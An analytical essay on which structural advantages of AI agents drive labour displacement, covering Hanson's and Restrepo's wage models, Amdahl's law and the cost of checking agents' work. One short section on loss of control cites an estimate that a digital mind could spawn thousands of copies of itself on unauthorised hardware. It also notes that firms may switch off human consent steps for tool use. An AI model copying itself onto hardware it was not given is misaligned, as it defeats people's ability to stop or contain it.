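# Which structural advantages make AI agents economically decisive: speed, parallelism, recall, tirelessness, copying and tool access

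## What the six advantages are and how to tell them apart

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that pursues a task over many steps and acts through other software. Firms use agents to write code, answer customers, search records and process forms, work they would otherwise pay people to do. That choice depends heavily on how skilled the agent is, but some differences would remain even if agents and people were equally skilled, because agents are software. They can work fast, run side by side, keep records and work without rest. Their owners can copy them, and they can operate other programs directly.

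The advantage that leads firms to replace people with agents may not be the one that adds most to the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Writers on AI often group the advantages together. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) lists freedom from fatigue, near-instant replication, simultaneous work in many places and cheap scaling in one sentence. The list is a fair description, but a manager or regulator can't tell from it which of the four is decisive.

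### How an agent works

Hannah Moran of Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces text, which is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call.

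In a small example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model requests a test run, which shows three failures. In the second, it requests the contents of the file and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and requests another test run, which passes. In the fourth, it tells the user in plain text that the bug is fixed. Larger jobs chain dozens of such calls.

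Everything in the loop accumulates in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. For Anthropic's larger models, the limit is a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, so the window holds about 400 pages. If a long job fills the window, the software replaces the older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost.

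### The six advantages

Speed means one agent finishes one piece of work in less time. A lawyer on the phone with a client needs the break clause in a forty-page lease, and the agent finds it before the call ends.

Parallelism means many agents working at the same time, on one job or on many. If a shop has 300 customer emails waiting the morning after a sale, 300 agents can answer them at once.

Recall is access to stored text and records without forgetting. An agent handling a complaint can draw on six years of correspondence with the customer. Recall covers only what someone stored and the agent actually retrieves, so it isn't perfect, although people sometimes call it that. Details can be lost, for example, in the summaries just described.

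Tirelessness means working at any hour and for any length of time, without fatigue, boredom or shift changes. For example, an agent can check expense claims at four in the morning and continue through 900 of them.

Copyability means that a trained worker can be duplicated, skills included, for the cost of the computing the copy runs on. A retailer that has set up an agent for its returns process can run the same agent in a new branch the next day, while a new clerk needs weeks of training.

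Tool access means an agent can use programs, databases and web services directly through code instead of a screen and mouse. For example, an agent can move 5,000 addresses between two databases by writing and running one short script. Anthropic notes that its model can only respond with text when it has no tools.

### Pairs that are easy to confuse

Speed gets one job done sooner, and parallelism gets many done at once. The difference matters most when the agent competes with a firm rather than a single worker. Sotala (2012) observed in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that human organisations can gain parallel speed by adding people, but not serial speed. A firm that wants 300 emails answered at once can, in principle, hire 300 people, but hiring won't make one person read a lease in a minute. How far parallelism can substitute for speed depends on how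 much of a job has to happen in sequence, as Amdahl's law describes.

Parallelism and copyability can each exist without the other. A call centre with 300 trained staff has parallelism, but it had to recruit and train every one of them. Someone who owns a trained model but has only enough hardware for one agent has copyability without parallelism. Copying saves the time and money needed to produce a worker. Sotala compared the two or three decades a person needs before doing productive work, and the $216,000 to $252,000 it costs to raise a child to eighteen in the United States, with a digital copy that costs only its hardware. Smaller savings of the same kind may matter more in practice. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that the overhead of explaining a client's needs to a new freelancer can make very small jobs not worth giving to a person.

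Copying also has a drawback, because copies of one AI model share the same strengths and weaknesses, whereas people differ. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a well-mixed human team can therefore outcompete AI that is more competent than the team's members.

Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, call digital labor non-rival, meaning that many users can draw on one trained model without wearing it out, but excludable, since its owner can restrict use through licences and fees. (The computing time behind each copy is as rival as any other machine time.) A firm that rents agents can therefore seldom copy the model itself, but it benefits indirectly from copying through a lower price and agents that arrive trained.

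Tirelessness can be mistaken for speed when output is counted per week. An agent that works at human pace for all 168 hours of a week does 4.2 times as much as a person who works 40. A manager who hands over a task at six in the evening and finds it done at nine the next morning may well call that fast, but working through the night wouldn't help a lawyer who needs an answer while still on the phone.

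Tirelessness also overlaps with copyability, at least in theory. Sotala reports a proposal by Carl Shulman for uploads (hypothetical human minds transferred to a computer), which is to save a copy while the mind is rested, then delete the working version when it tires and start the saved one.

### Removing one advantage at a time

One way to tell the six advantages apart is to imagine removing one from an agent while keeping its skill and price the same. If a buyer would then go back to hiring people, that advantage was decisive for that job.

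Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to match one invoice to its purchase order, and a firm has 2,000 invoices to clear in two days. That is 200 hours of work. Ten agents, each ten times as fast as the clerk, finish in two hours. Ten agents at the clerk's pace, or one fast agent, need 20 hours and still meet the deadline, so speed and parallelism each seem dispensable. But a single agent at the clerk's pace, with neither advantage, takes more than eight days, so the firm brings in thirteen clerks. The 20-hour figures also assume work through the night. On eight-hour days, the job would run into a third day and miss the deadline.

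If the buyer stops choosing the agent once an advantage is removed, that advantage was needed. A buyer who stays with the agent doesn't show that the advantage was unimportant, because the other advantages may have made up for its loss.

Holding skill fixed is also awkward, because some of the advantages can increase it. A fast model can use the time it saves to reason for longer, and several agents can attempt the same problem so that someone can pick the best answer. It makes more sense to hold constant the quality of the finished work and the human time and money spent deciding whether it is acceptable.

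Price causes the most trouble. Agents tend to be fast and cheap together: *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) measured about 88 percent less time and at least 90 percent lower cost than human workers on the same tasks. And the low price is partly a product of the other advantages. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows how this works for parallelism. To produce one token, a chip has to read the whole model from its memory, and a single reading can serve many customers' requests together. In the simplest case, with one chip and short prompts, the chip time needed per token is

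$$\max\left(\frac{pN}{bB},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, $p$ the bytes that each takes up, $B$ the speed of the memory in bytes per second, $C$ the chip's arithmetic operations per second and $b$ the number of requests served together. The left-hand term, the cost of reading memory, shrinks as $b$ grows, until arithmetic becomes the limit at $b^* = pC/2B$. For Nvidia's H100 chip at 16-bit precision, Erdil's figures put that point at around 300 requests. A provider that served customers one at a time would need roughly 300 times as much chip time per token. "Remove parallelism, hold price fixed" therefore describes a provider that could not exist, or not for long. The test is still worth running on paper, because it separates what buyers want from parallelism itself (300 emails answered this morning) from what they get through the bill.

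Speed can be priced almost in isolation, because AI companies sell the same model at different speeds. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the output speed with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". At December 2026 prices, a million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20 at standard speed, $40 in fast mode, and $10 in batches for customers who can wait. OpenAI also charges double for fast mode on its GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's first version of fast mode, for an earlier model, cost up to six times the standard rate. Anthropic recommended it for live debugging and other urgent work, and standard speed for long autonomous runs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. That advice suggests extra speed is worth paying for mainly when a person is waiting.

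It is less clear how much buyers value speed in general. Erdil could match 2024 prices by assuming that a token's value rises with about the cube of its speed, which would justify paying eight times as much for twice the speed. If every customer felt that way, nobody would buy the standard service at today's prices. His calculation assumes one representative customer, and actual customers evidently differ. Fast mode also only lets us compare a fast agent with a faster one, so we can't tell from it how many buyers would go back to using people if agents slowed to human pace.

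### How earlier lists divide the ground

Sotala's survey, written before language-model agents existed, sorts the possible advantages of digital minds into four groups. Hardware advantages are faster serial processing, more parallel processing and more memory. Self-improvement advantages include better algorithms and a motivational system the mind can modify. Co-operative advantages include copying, the transfer of skills, better communication and perfect co-operation between copies. The last group is human handicaps, such as biased reasoning.

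Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, has a shorter list. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), he credited computers with speed, scale and scope, and had in mind attacks that start in milliseconds and infect millions of machines. *Where AI Provides Value*, a June 2025 essay he wrote with Nathan Sanders for Schneier on Security, adds sophistication and applies the list to jobs. Scale means doing in millions of places what a person does well in one, scope means doing more kinds of things than any one person can, and sophistication means weighing more factors than a person can follow. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI need not be more accurate than people, since being "adequate and scalable" can be enough, and that it helps where one of the four is a bottleneck. By their account, suggested replies to text messages annoy people because writing a short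 message was already quick. This bottleneck criterion is close to the removal test.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives a third list: input and output speed, internal processing speed, memory, the ability to move between computers, lossless copying and the sharing of experience.

| Advantage | Sotala | Schneier on Security | Genewein and colleagues |
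|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Serial processing power | Speed | Input/output speed; processing speed |
| Parallelism | Mostly under copyability | Scale | Under processing speed and replication |
| Recall | Memory | No separate place | Working memory and memorization |
| Tirelessness | Under modifiable motivation | No separate place | No separate place |
| Copyability | Copyability; transfer of skills | Scale | Lossless replication; sharing of experience |
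| Tool access | Missing | Missing | Missing |

None of the three lists separates parallelism cleanly from the other advantages. Sotala's "parallel power" means more trains of thought within one mind, so a group of agents has to be counted under copying. Scale, in the 2025 essay, covers both running many workers and not having to train them. Tirelessness gets little attention in any of the lists. Tool access is missing from all three, perhaps because it seems too obvious to list for a mind that already runs on a computer. It isn't obvious for a language model, which produces text that someone has to connect to a database or a payment system.

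Scope, sophistication and freedom from bias are on the lists but fall outside the six advantages because they are forms of skill. An agent and a worker who were equally able would not differ in them.

### Displacement and loss of control

Displacement is work that buyers used to pay people to do and that AI now does. It is narrower than the work AI could do, because a firm may own a capable agent and still keep its staff. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain AI systems whose actions they do not want. Sotala framed the danger as digital minds whose goals differ greatly from humanity's and which, as a group, have more power to achieve them. By this definition, people could lose control without anyone having lost a job.

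An advantage can therefore matter a lot in the labour market and little for control, or the reverse. A customer who accepts batch processing at half price shows that extra speed is worth little for that job, but a few seconds can matter a great deal to a supervisor trying to stop an agent that is deleting the wrong files. In the labour market, the provider makes copies of the agent and the buyer pays for the work. For control, the important case is a system that starts copies of itself on hardware nobody gave it. Sotala estimated in 2012 that a digital mind no better at hacking than the best malware authors could spawn about 12,000 copies that way.

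Tool access affects both savings and human oversight. Anthropic's software lets an operator block a tool, approve it in advance or require a person's consent for each use. Each consent step takes staff time, so a firm that wants the full saving has a reason to turn it off, which also removes a chance for someone to refuse.

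## Economic theory of workers that can be copied

When pay rises in a trade, more people train for it, but training takes years. The owner of an AI agent can add another trained worker as soon as there is hardware to run it on. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked out in 1994 how this would limit wages. Recent models of AI and growth imply a similar limit through different reasoning.

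### Hanson's contract lawyer

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) imagines an uploaded human mind who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her skills but none of her possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy's wages would give it a life worth living. She may agree even if the copy has to repay a loan for its hardware out of those wages. So she will accept another copy only if she expects it to earn at least some minimum income.

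As long as contract lawyers earn more than that, more copies are worth making. Each copy adds to the supply and pushes the wage down, until the wage reaches her minimum and copying stops. Uploads who want more money stop copying sooner. The wage therefore settles near the minimum of whoever will work for least, and a large share of contract lawyers are copies of that person. Many of the old lawyers lose their work, even though there are more contract lawyers than before.

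The minimum itself tends to fall, because uploads who accept low pay multiply and lenders look for more like them. In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expected pay to end at "machine-subsistence levels", enough for a few watts of power, a network connection, occasional spare parts and rent on a tiny body.

The argument is simpler for AI agents because they need no minimum income. The lowest price is the one that just covers the provider's costs, and competition between providers pushes the price towards it.

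### Spreading the cost of training

Hanson listed those costs in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage for a job falls to the rent of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two workers to compete. For an hour of work, that comes to

$$w = r + \frac{T}{nk} + m$$

where $r$ is the hourly rent of the hardware, $T$ the cost of training, $n$ the number of copies, $k$ the hours each copy works before the training goes out of date, and $m$ the extra that attracts a competitor.

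Suppose a provider spends $40 million training an agent to give tax advice, the training stays useful for a year, and the hardware rents for $3 an hour. If 100 copies each work 8,000 hours, training adds $50 to the $3 hourly cost. With 100,000 copies, it adds five cents. This is why Hanson expected firms to train a few machines intensively and copy the best of them, whereas they now train each worker separately.

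The same calculation shows how copying can make tirelessness less important. If each copy worked only a human year of 2,000 hours, training would add $200 an hour with 100 copies, but still only 20 cents with 100,000. This assumes that someone else rents the hardware overnight. Hanson's uploads do get tired, but replacing tired copies with rested ones, as Shulman proposes, also saves hardware, because a copy that ends after eight hours needs a third as much per hour worked as one that rests for the other sixteen. Hanson's argument doesn't rely on speed either, since he assumes that running a mind twice as fast costs twice as much. The argument would fail without copying, because every lawyer would need her own years of training.

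### What has to be true for wages to fall that far

Hanson assumes free entry, meaning that anyone who can profit from another copy may make one. A single upload's owner, or a few owners who agreed among themselves, could keep pay high by limiting the number of copies. He thought some families of copies might therefore decide centrally how many copies to make. In a mailing-list post from July 2000, he added that intellectual property could hold wages above the cost of hardware and energy until competitors found substitutes. Intellectual property protects today's agents in this way, so the margin $m$ could stay large for some time, which would leave the buyer of an agent with less of the saving.

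The argument also depends on plentiful hardware. If chips are scarce, their owners can charge a high rent, and a wage equal to the cost of hardware is then not low. Hanson guessed in 2008 that the first human-level machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

The most important assumption is that machines can replace people completely. Hanson compared human tasks to land and machine tasks to a rising sea. Automation raises the value of the tasks people still do, as mass production did for the work of car designers, and lowers pay for people whose tasks machines take over. Some tasks may stay with people, for instance if rich people want human servants.

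Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* quantifies this. While machine workers are too expensive to build, cheaper computers raise human wages. Once machine workers are worth building, wages fall as fast as computer prices. With cautious parameters, economic growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent. But if jobs that only people can do keep even a 5 percent share of output, compared with labour's earlier 25 percent, average wages rise with the economy again, although this wouldn't help a displaced lawyer who can't do those jobs. Growth is then somewhat slower, with output doubling every 27 months instead of every 18.

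### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, starts with compute that is scarce and works out what people are worth beside it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes two assumptions. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. The other is that the world's compute keeps growing without limit. The quantity of some type of work $\omega$ is

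$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where $L$ is the work people do, $Q$ the compute assigned to it, and $\alpha$ the compute needed to reproduce one unit of human work. A job that is hard for machines has a high $\alpha$. Restrepo treats even a therapist's human touch this way, as a shortfall that enough compute could make up.

He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and moving goods. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without its price rising excessively. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics.

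In the long run, compute does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people produced energy, for example, their limited number would make the energy supply grow more slowly than everything else. Energy would become extremely valuable, and moving compute into energy production would be profitable. In conference slides, Restrepo asks, "What good is a world with abundance of bread and no wine?" The question answers a possible objection from trade theory, that people and machines should each specialise in what they do comparatively well, like one country making wine and another bread.

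Output then becomes linear in compute. Before AGI, people and machines multiply each other's value, so more machines with the same number of people bring diminishing gains. Once compute can do every bottleneck task, an hour of human work on a task is worth exactly the $\alpha$ units of compute it saves. People and machines can go into a single pool, measured in compute, and doubling the pool doubles output. If all work is bottleneck work,

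$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s \mathrm{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\right)$$

Here $A$ is the output from one unit of compute, $H(s)$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $\mathrm{CEU}(s)$, short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to reproduce the work of one such person on the task where doing so takes the most compute. Each person earns $A \times \mathrm{CEU}(s)$, because an employer who had to pay more would rent the compute instead.

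People who do supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than this. Restrepo's July 2025 draft gives a short proof. Moving compute into such a job would sacrifice output worth $A\alpha$ elsewhere. If employers choose not to automate the job, the worker's output must be worth less than $A\alpha$, and so must the wage. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but he only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. This is also less comforting than it sounds, because the surviving jobs survive by costing less than the compute needed to replace them.

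Labour's share of income falls towards zero because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't keep pace. By Restrepo's figures, this could take a long time. He estimates that the world's computers perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second and treats each person as equivalent to between $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$. Eight billion people would then still have thousands to millions of times the computing capacity of the machines. The shift would come much sooner if software could reproduce human work with far less computation than a brain uses.

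### An hour of work at $3 and at $40

Suppose insurance clerks earn $25 an hour, and an agent can reproduce an hour of their work with compute that rents for $3. Insurers switch to agents, and a clerk who wants to stay can charge no more than $3 an hour. Clerks who can do work that costs more to reproduce therefore move to that work.

Then drug companies and chip designers find new uses for the same hardware and bid up the rent until the compute for that hour costs $40. The agent is as skilled, as fast and as easy to copy as before, but an insurer now saves $15 by hiring a clerk at $25. If claims handling is supplementary and there are plenty of clerks, the work can stay with people at $25. If it is a bottleneck, insurers need more and more of it and compete for a limited number of clerks. Clerks' pay rises to $40, and insurers then start renting compute again for the extra claims.

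Copying an AI agent costs almost nothing, but running each copy uses compute that someone else may pay more for. An agent that could replace a worker may therefore not do so, even if it has all six advantages.

The example also shows why Restrepo expects displacement to be gradual in some circumstances and sudden in others. If compute is the limit, the compute needed to do an hour of the clerk's work costs perhaps $200 at first and gets cheaper as companies build data centres. Insurers automate the first claims when that cost falls to the clerks' hourly wage. Clerks' pay then falls in step with the price of compute, while they gradually move to other tasks.

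If the technology is the limit, compute already costs only $3 an hour, but nobody knows how to make it handle claims. The clerks' $25 includes a premium for a skill that has no substitute. When someone finds the method, the cost of an hour's work drops from $25 to $3, and employment in claims handling falls too. Clerks who have no other task to move to also see their pay fall to $3. Copying helps to make the change abrupt, because once one agent works, copies of it can supply the whole industry without separate training.

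Current prices look more like the sudden case, because the agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* were much cheaper than people. That comparison leaves out some costs, including the time people spend checking the work. If agents are also much cheaper in other office work, most office jobs remain because they involve something agents can't yet do reliably, and displacement would come in jumps as agents become able to do each of these things.

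### Objections to Restrepo's model

Restrepo argues that workers as a group end up better paid than they were before AI, because otherwise a group of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that this compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Moving from partial to full automation might leave workers worse off, and wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

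In his chapter, Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout the transition if compute is the limit, but can drop suddenly along the way if technology is. Current agent prices suggest that technology is the limit, and his results are less reassuring in that case.

The no-AGI zone also needs land, energy and materials. Thompson and colleagues note that scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals could limit growth whatever AI can do. Restrepo concedes that the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for these inputs, but expects AGI to expand their supply. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. A rise in combined income would do little for a worker who owns no land. Epoch AI, a research group, treats AGI as a vast increase in the supply of labour, and on that view wages fall unless capital or technology keeps pace.

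Compute may be unable to replace some work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch because they are human. They don't think such work would stop growth, which only requires enough automated tasks for output to keep expanding. Restrepo writes in his slides that work with cultural value is hard to imagine as a bottleneck, and that even if it were one, it would support rising wages for only a few people.

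Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, makes a stronger case for physical work, which can take far more computation than reasoning. In his numerical example, machines can take over the cognitive half of the economy after about 11 years and the physical half after about 92, and labour keeps roughly half of income in between. Agents that act only through software would therefore displace office workers long before anyone else. Restrepo's $\alpha$ already varies by task, although Bara presents different compute requirements for different tasks as a departure from Restrepo. His model does depart from Restrepo's when he assumes that some physical tasks stay impossible however much compute is available, or that compute stops growing. Either assumption would leave labour with a lasting share of income.

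Finally, Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo takes growth in compute for granted. Annual gains in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. They also cite a study estimating that, for tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. However, by their own figures, better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. Slower improvement in chips would delay Restrepo's end state, and the economy might never reach it if compute stopped growing altogether.

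### Knowledge without its holder's time

An experienced tax lawyer knows things she can't write down, so a client who wants her knowledge has to buy her time. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study what happens when AI removes that limit. In their model, each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge $z$, the share of problems they can solve. People who get stuck can ask an expert, but each request takes up a fraction $h$ of the expert's time. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and save the experts for exceptions. One expert can support

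$$n(z) = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers. AI turns each unit of compute into an agent with a fixed level of knowledge, $z_{AI}$, which firms can use on all the available compute at once. Ide and Talamàs assume that compute is abundant, so there are more agents than people can work with. Some agents have to work alone, and the rent of an agent equals what it produces that way. Balsinde, in *Introducing AI Agents*, a summary of a talk by Talamàs, notes that this also fixes the wage of people with the same knowledge as the AI.

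Suppose agents can solve half of all problems, an expert can solve 90 percent, and each request for help takes a tenth of the expert's time. One expert can then support 20 agents working on one problem each. Together they solve 18 problems. The agents' rent equals the value of 10 solved problems, which leaves 8 for the expert, compared with 0.9 from working alone. In this example, copying one level of knowledge makes the knowledge above it more valuable.

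Some other people lose, and who they are depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as ordinary workers, the least knowledgeable lose, because they compete with agents and the best experts switch to supporting agents. If it knows as much as the experts, the least knowledgeable gain cheap help, and the experts it has overtaken lose. The effects in this model also depend on whether the AI can work autonomously. If it can only give advice, the least knowledgeable benefit most, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI.

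No firm in the model uses agents in both roles, because an agent can't solve a problem that an identical agent has failed to solve. Human time remains the scarce resource. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the same idea to checking agents' work. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work than people and agents can do. This rules out unemployment, so their results describe changes in jobs and pay, but not how many people would end up without work.

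### Firms made entirely of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines companies in which AIs as capable as people do every job, including management. He was 25 percent confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

A firm that spreads the cost of training over thousands of copies can afford to give them expertise in every relevant field, and it can copy whole teams that work well together. It can also merge what the copies learn, so that a central model draws on every customer conversation and engineering decision. Each job costs only the compute it uses, so the firm spends most on the decisions that are worth most. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running an AI chief executive. For particular jobs, the firm can distil the model into smaller, specialised versions. Firms could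 also evolve. A successful company can't reproduce itself today because its culture and know-how are in its staff, but an automated company could copy its entire organisation, and markets would select among the results.

The case for copying is the most solid. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs explain in *Transformative AI and Firms* that copying a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) passes on even know-how that nobody could put into words. Merging what the copies learn is more speculative. Patel expects the firm to preserve everything that millions of copies learn, and suggests doing so through summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the model. Summaries, at least, lose detail in today's agents.

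Patel also writes that another copy of a top engineer would cost pennies. Making the copy may cost that little, but running it costs whatever other users would pay for the compute. If an hour of engineering needed the same $40 of compute as the insurance example, a thousand engineers would cost $40,000 an hour.

He doesn't think one firm would necessarily take over the economy, because internal plans can drift away from reality unless profits and losses correct them. He also expects shareholders, who know almost nothing about the firm, to struggle to oversee managers who know everything about it. If every firm can rent equally good workers, those workers no longer give any firm an advantage over its competitors. In Patel's example, General Motors could match Tesla's engineers but would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it.

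## Economic theory of what limits the gains: serial steps, checking and hand-offs

A firm that can rent any number of agents still has to wait for steps that must happen in order, and someone has to decide whether the work is good enough. Simple formulas for these two limits show which of the six advantages is worth paying for in a given job.

### Work that can't be divided

Suppose a job takes one agent one unit of time, and $n$ agents can share a fraction $f$ of it. The shared part then takes $f/n$ and the rest still takes $1-f$, so the job gets faster by a factor of

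$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), Amdahl argued for making single processors faster instead of combining many.

Say a law firm has to review a company's contracts before a client buys it. One agent needs ten hours: half an hour to settle what to look for, nine hours to read, and half an hour to write the conclusions. Only the reading can be divided among agents, so $f = 0.9$. Sixteen agents would finish the reading in 34 minutes and the whole job in 1 hour 34 minutes, 6.4 times faster than one agent. A thousand agents would be 9.9 times faster, and however many were added, the speedup could never exceed ten times.

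This limit doesn't apply to speed as long as agents do every step. One agent working ten times as fast finishes in an hour, and no number of ordinary agents could finish sooner. But if a human partner has to settle the scope and write the conclusions, making agents faster has the same maximum gain as adding more of them.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied with results from Sandia National Laboratories. On a machine with 1,024 processors, three engineering programs ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster, although serial work took up 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time. With those percentages, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson attributed the difference to people taking on larger problems when they have more processors, which increases the divisible work but leaves the serial work about the same.

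With sixteen agents, the law firm could read sixteen times as many contracts in its ten hours. One agent would need 145 hours for that, so the gain is 14.5-fold. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer for the larger job, because the serial hour is less than 1 percent of 145 hours. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that the two laws seem to conflict because Gustafson measures the serial share against the time of the parallel run, while Amdahl measures it against the time one agent would take.

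His reply applies when the buyer wants the larger job. For example, a client who used to pay for a review of a sample of the contracts may be glad to have them all read. But this doesn't help a client who needs an answer about one small company by lunchtime.

Amdahl's law also assumes that coordinating agents adds no overhead. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that such overhead matters most in research. Doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second discovery is worth almost nothing. Experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

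Copies are easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. So copying makes it easy to add workers, but each extra one is worth less. If tools for dividing and recombining work improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, AI progress after automation could accelerate less than standard growth models imply, or stop accelerating. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has measured this.

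### The cost of one accepted piece of work

A buyer pays for attempts that fail as well as those that succeed, and for someone to tell them apart. Let $c$ be the cost of running the agent once, $v$ the cost of checking the result, and $a$ the acceptance rate, the share of attempts that are good enough. Suppose a person checks every attempt, and each one succeeds or fails independently of the others. The buyer always needs a first attempt, and with probability $1-a$ is then back at the start. The expected number of attempts $N$ therefore satisfies $N = 1 + (1-a)N$, which gives $N = 1/a$. One accepted piece of work costs

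$$C = \frac{c+v}{a}$$

One trial that gave agents and people the same work put the cost of a run at $2.39. As an illustration, if each check cost $8 and half of the attempts were acceptable, an accepted piece would cost $20.78 on average, of which $16 would be checking.

Lower AI prices reduce only $c$. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It tracks the cheapest way to reach set scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents a question less than 18 months later. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows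 to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

If the run cost in the example fell 13-fold, an accepted piece of work would cost $16.37 instead of $20.78. Another year at that rate would bring it to $16.03, and it could never go below $16. With AI prices unchanged, halving the checking cost would cut the original $20.78 to $12.78, and raising the acceptance rate from a half to three quarters would cut it to $13.85. Benchmarks come with answer keys, so a price per benchmark score leaves out checking, which is most of what this buyer pays for. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

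The result depends on the invented $8 cost of checking. If an automatic test could check the work for five cents, an accepted piece would cost $4.88, nearly all of it for running the agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect low costs to let agents keep trying after repeated failures until they succeed, which is plausible where checks are this cheap. A compiler, which agents have built, is a favourable case because test programs show whether it works, while no such test exists for a tax opinion.

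An agent's work may also be rejected. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Suppose a person would do the same job for $25. At $10.39 per checked attempt, the agent is cheaper if more than 42 percent of its attempts are acceptable. This assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which is doubtful when the retry comes from a copy with the same weaknesses. In the worst case, the agent always succeeds at half of the jobs and never at the other half. The buyer then does best to hand a job to a person after one failure, at an average cost of $10.39 plus half of $25, or $22.89. That saves $2.11 per job, half of the $4.22 the buyer would save if every attempt had a 50 percent chance of success.

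### What each advantage changes

| Advantage | Run cost | Checking cost | Acceptance rate | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Higher, at fast-mode prices | No change | No change | Shorter |
| Parallelism | Lower, through shared hardware | No change | No change | Shorter, up to Amdahl's limit |
| Recall | Higher, because the agent reads more | Lower, if it points to the record | Higher | Little change |
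| Tirelessness | Little change | No change | No change | Shorter |
| Copyability | Lower, through shared training costs | No change | No change | Shorter, with no training period |
| Tool access | Lower, if a script replaces many steps | Lower, through automatic tests | Higher, if the agent tests its own work | Shorter |

Speed and tirelessness mostly change when the work arrives. Extra speed can make the agent the worse choice. If fast mode doubled the $2.39, an accepted piece would cost $25.56, which is more than the person costs. A buyer who uses the extra speed for longer reasoning may get better work but won't get it sooner.

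In this example, recall and tool access could lower the cost the most, because only they can reduce checking or raise acceptance. An agent that has read the client's earlier complaints is less likely to offend the client, and one that can run the tests will catch some of its own mistakes.

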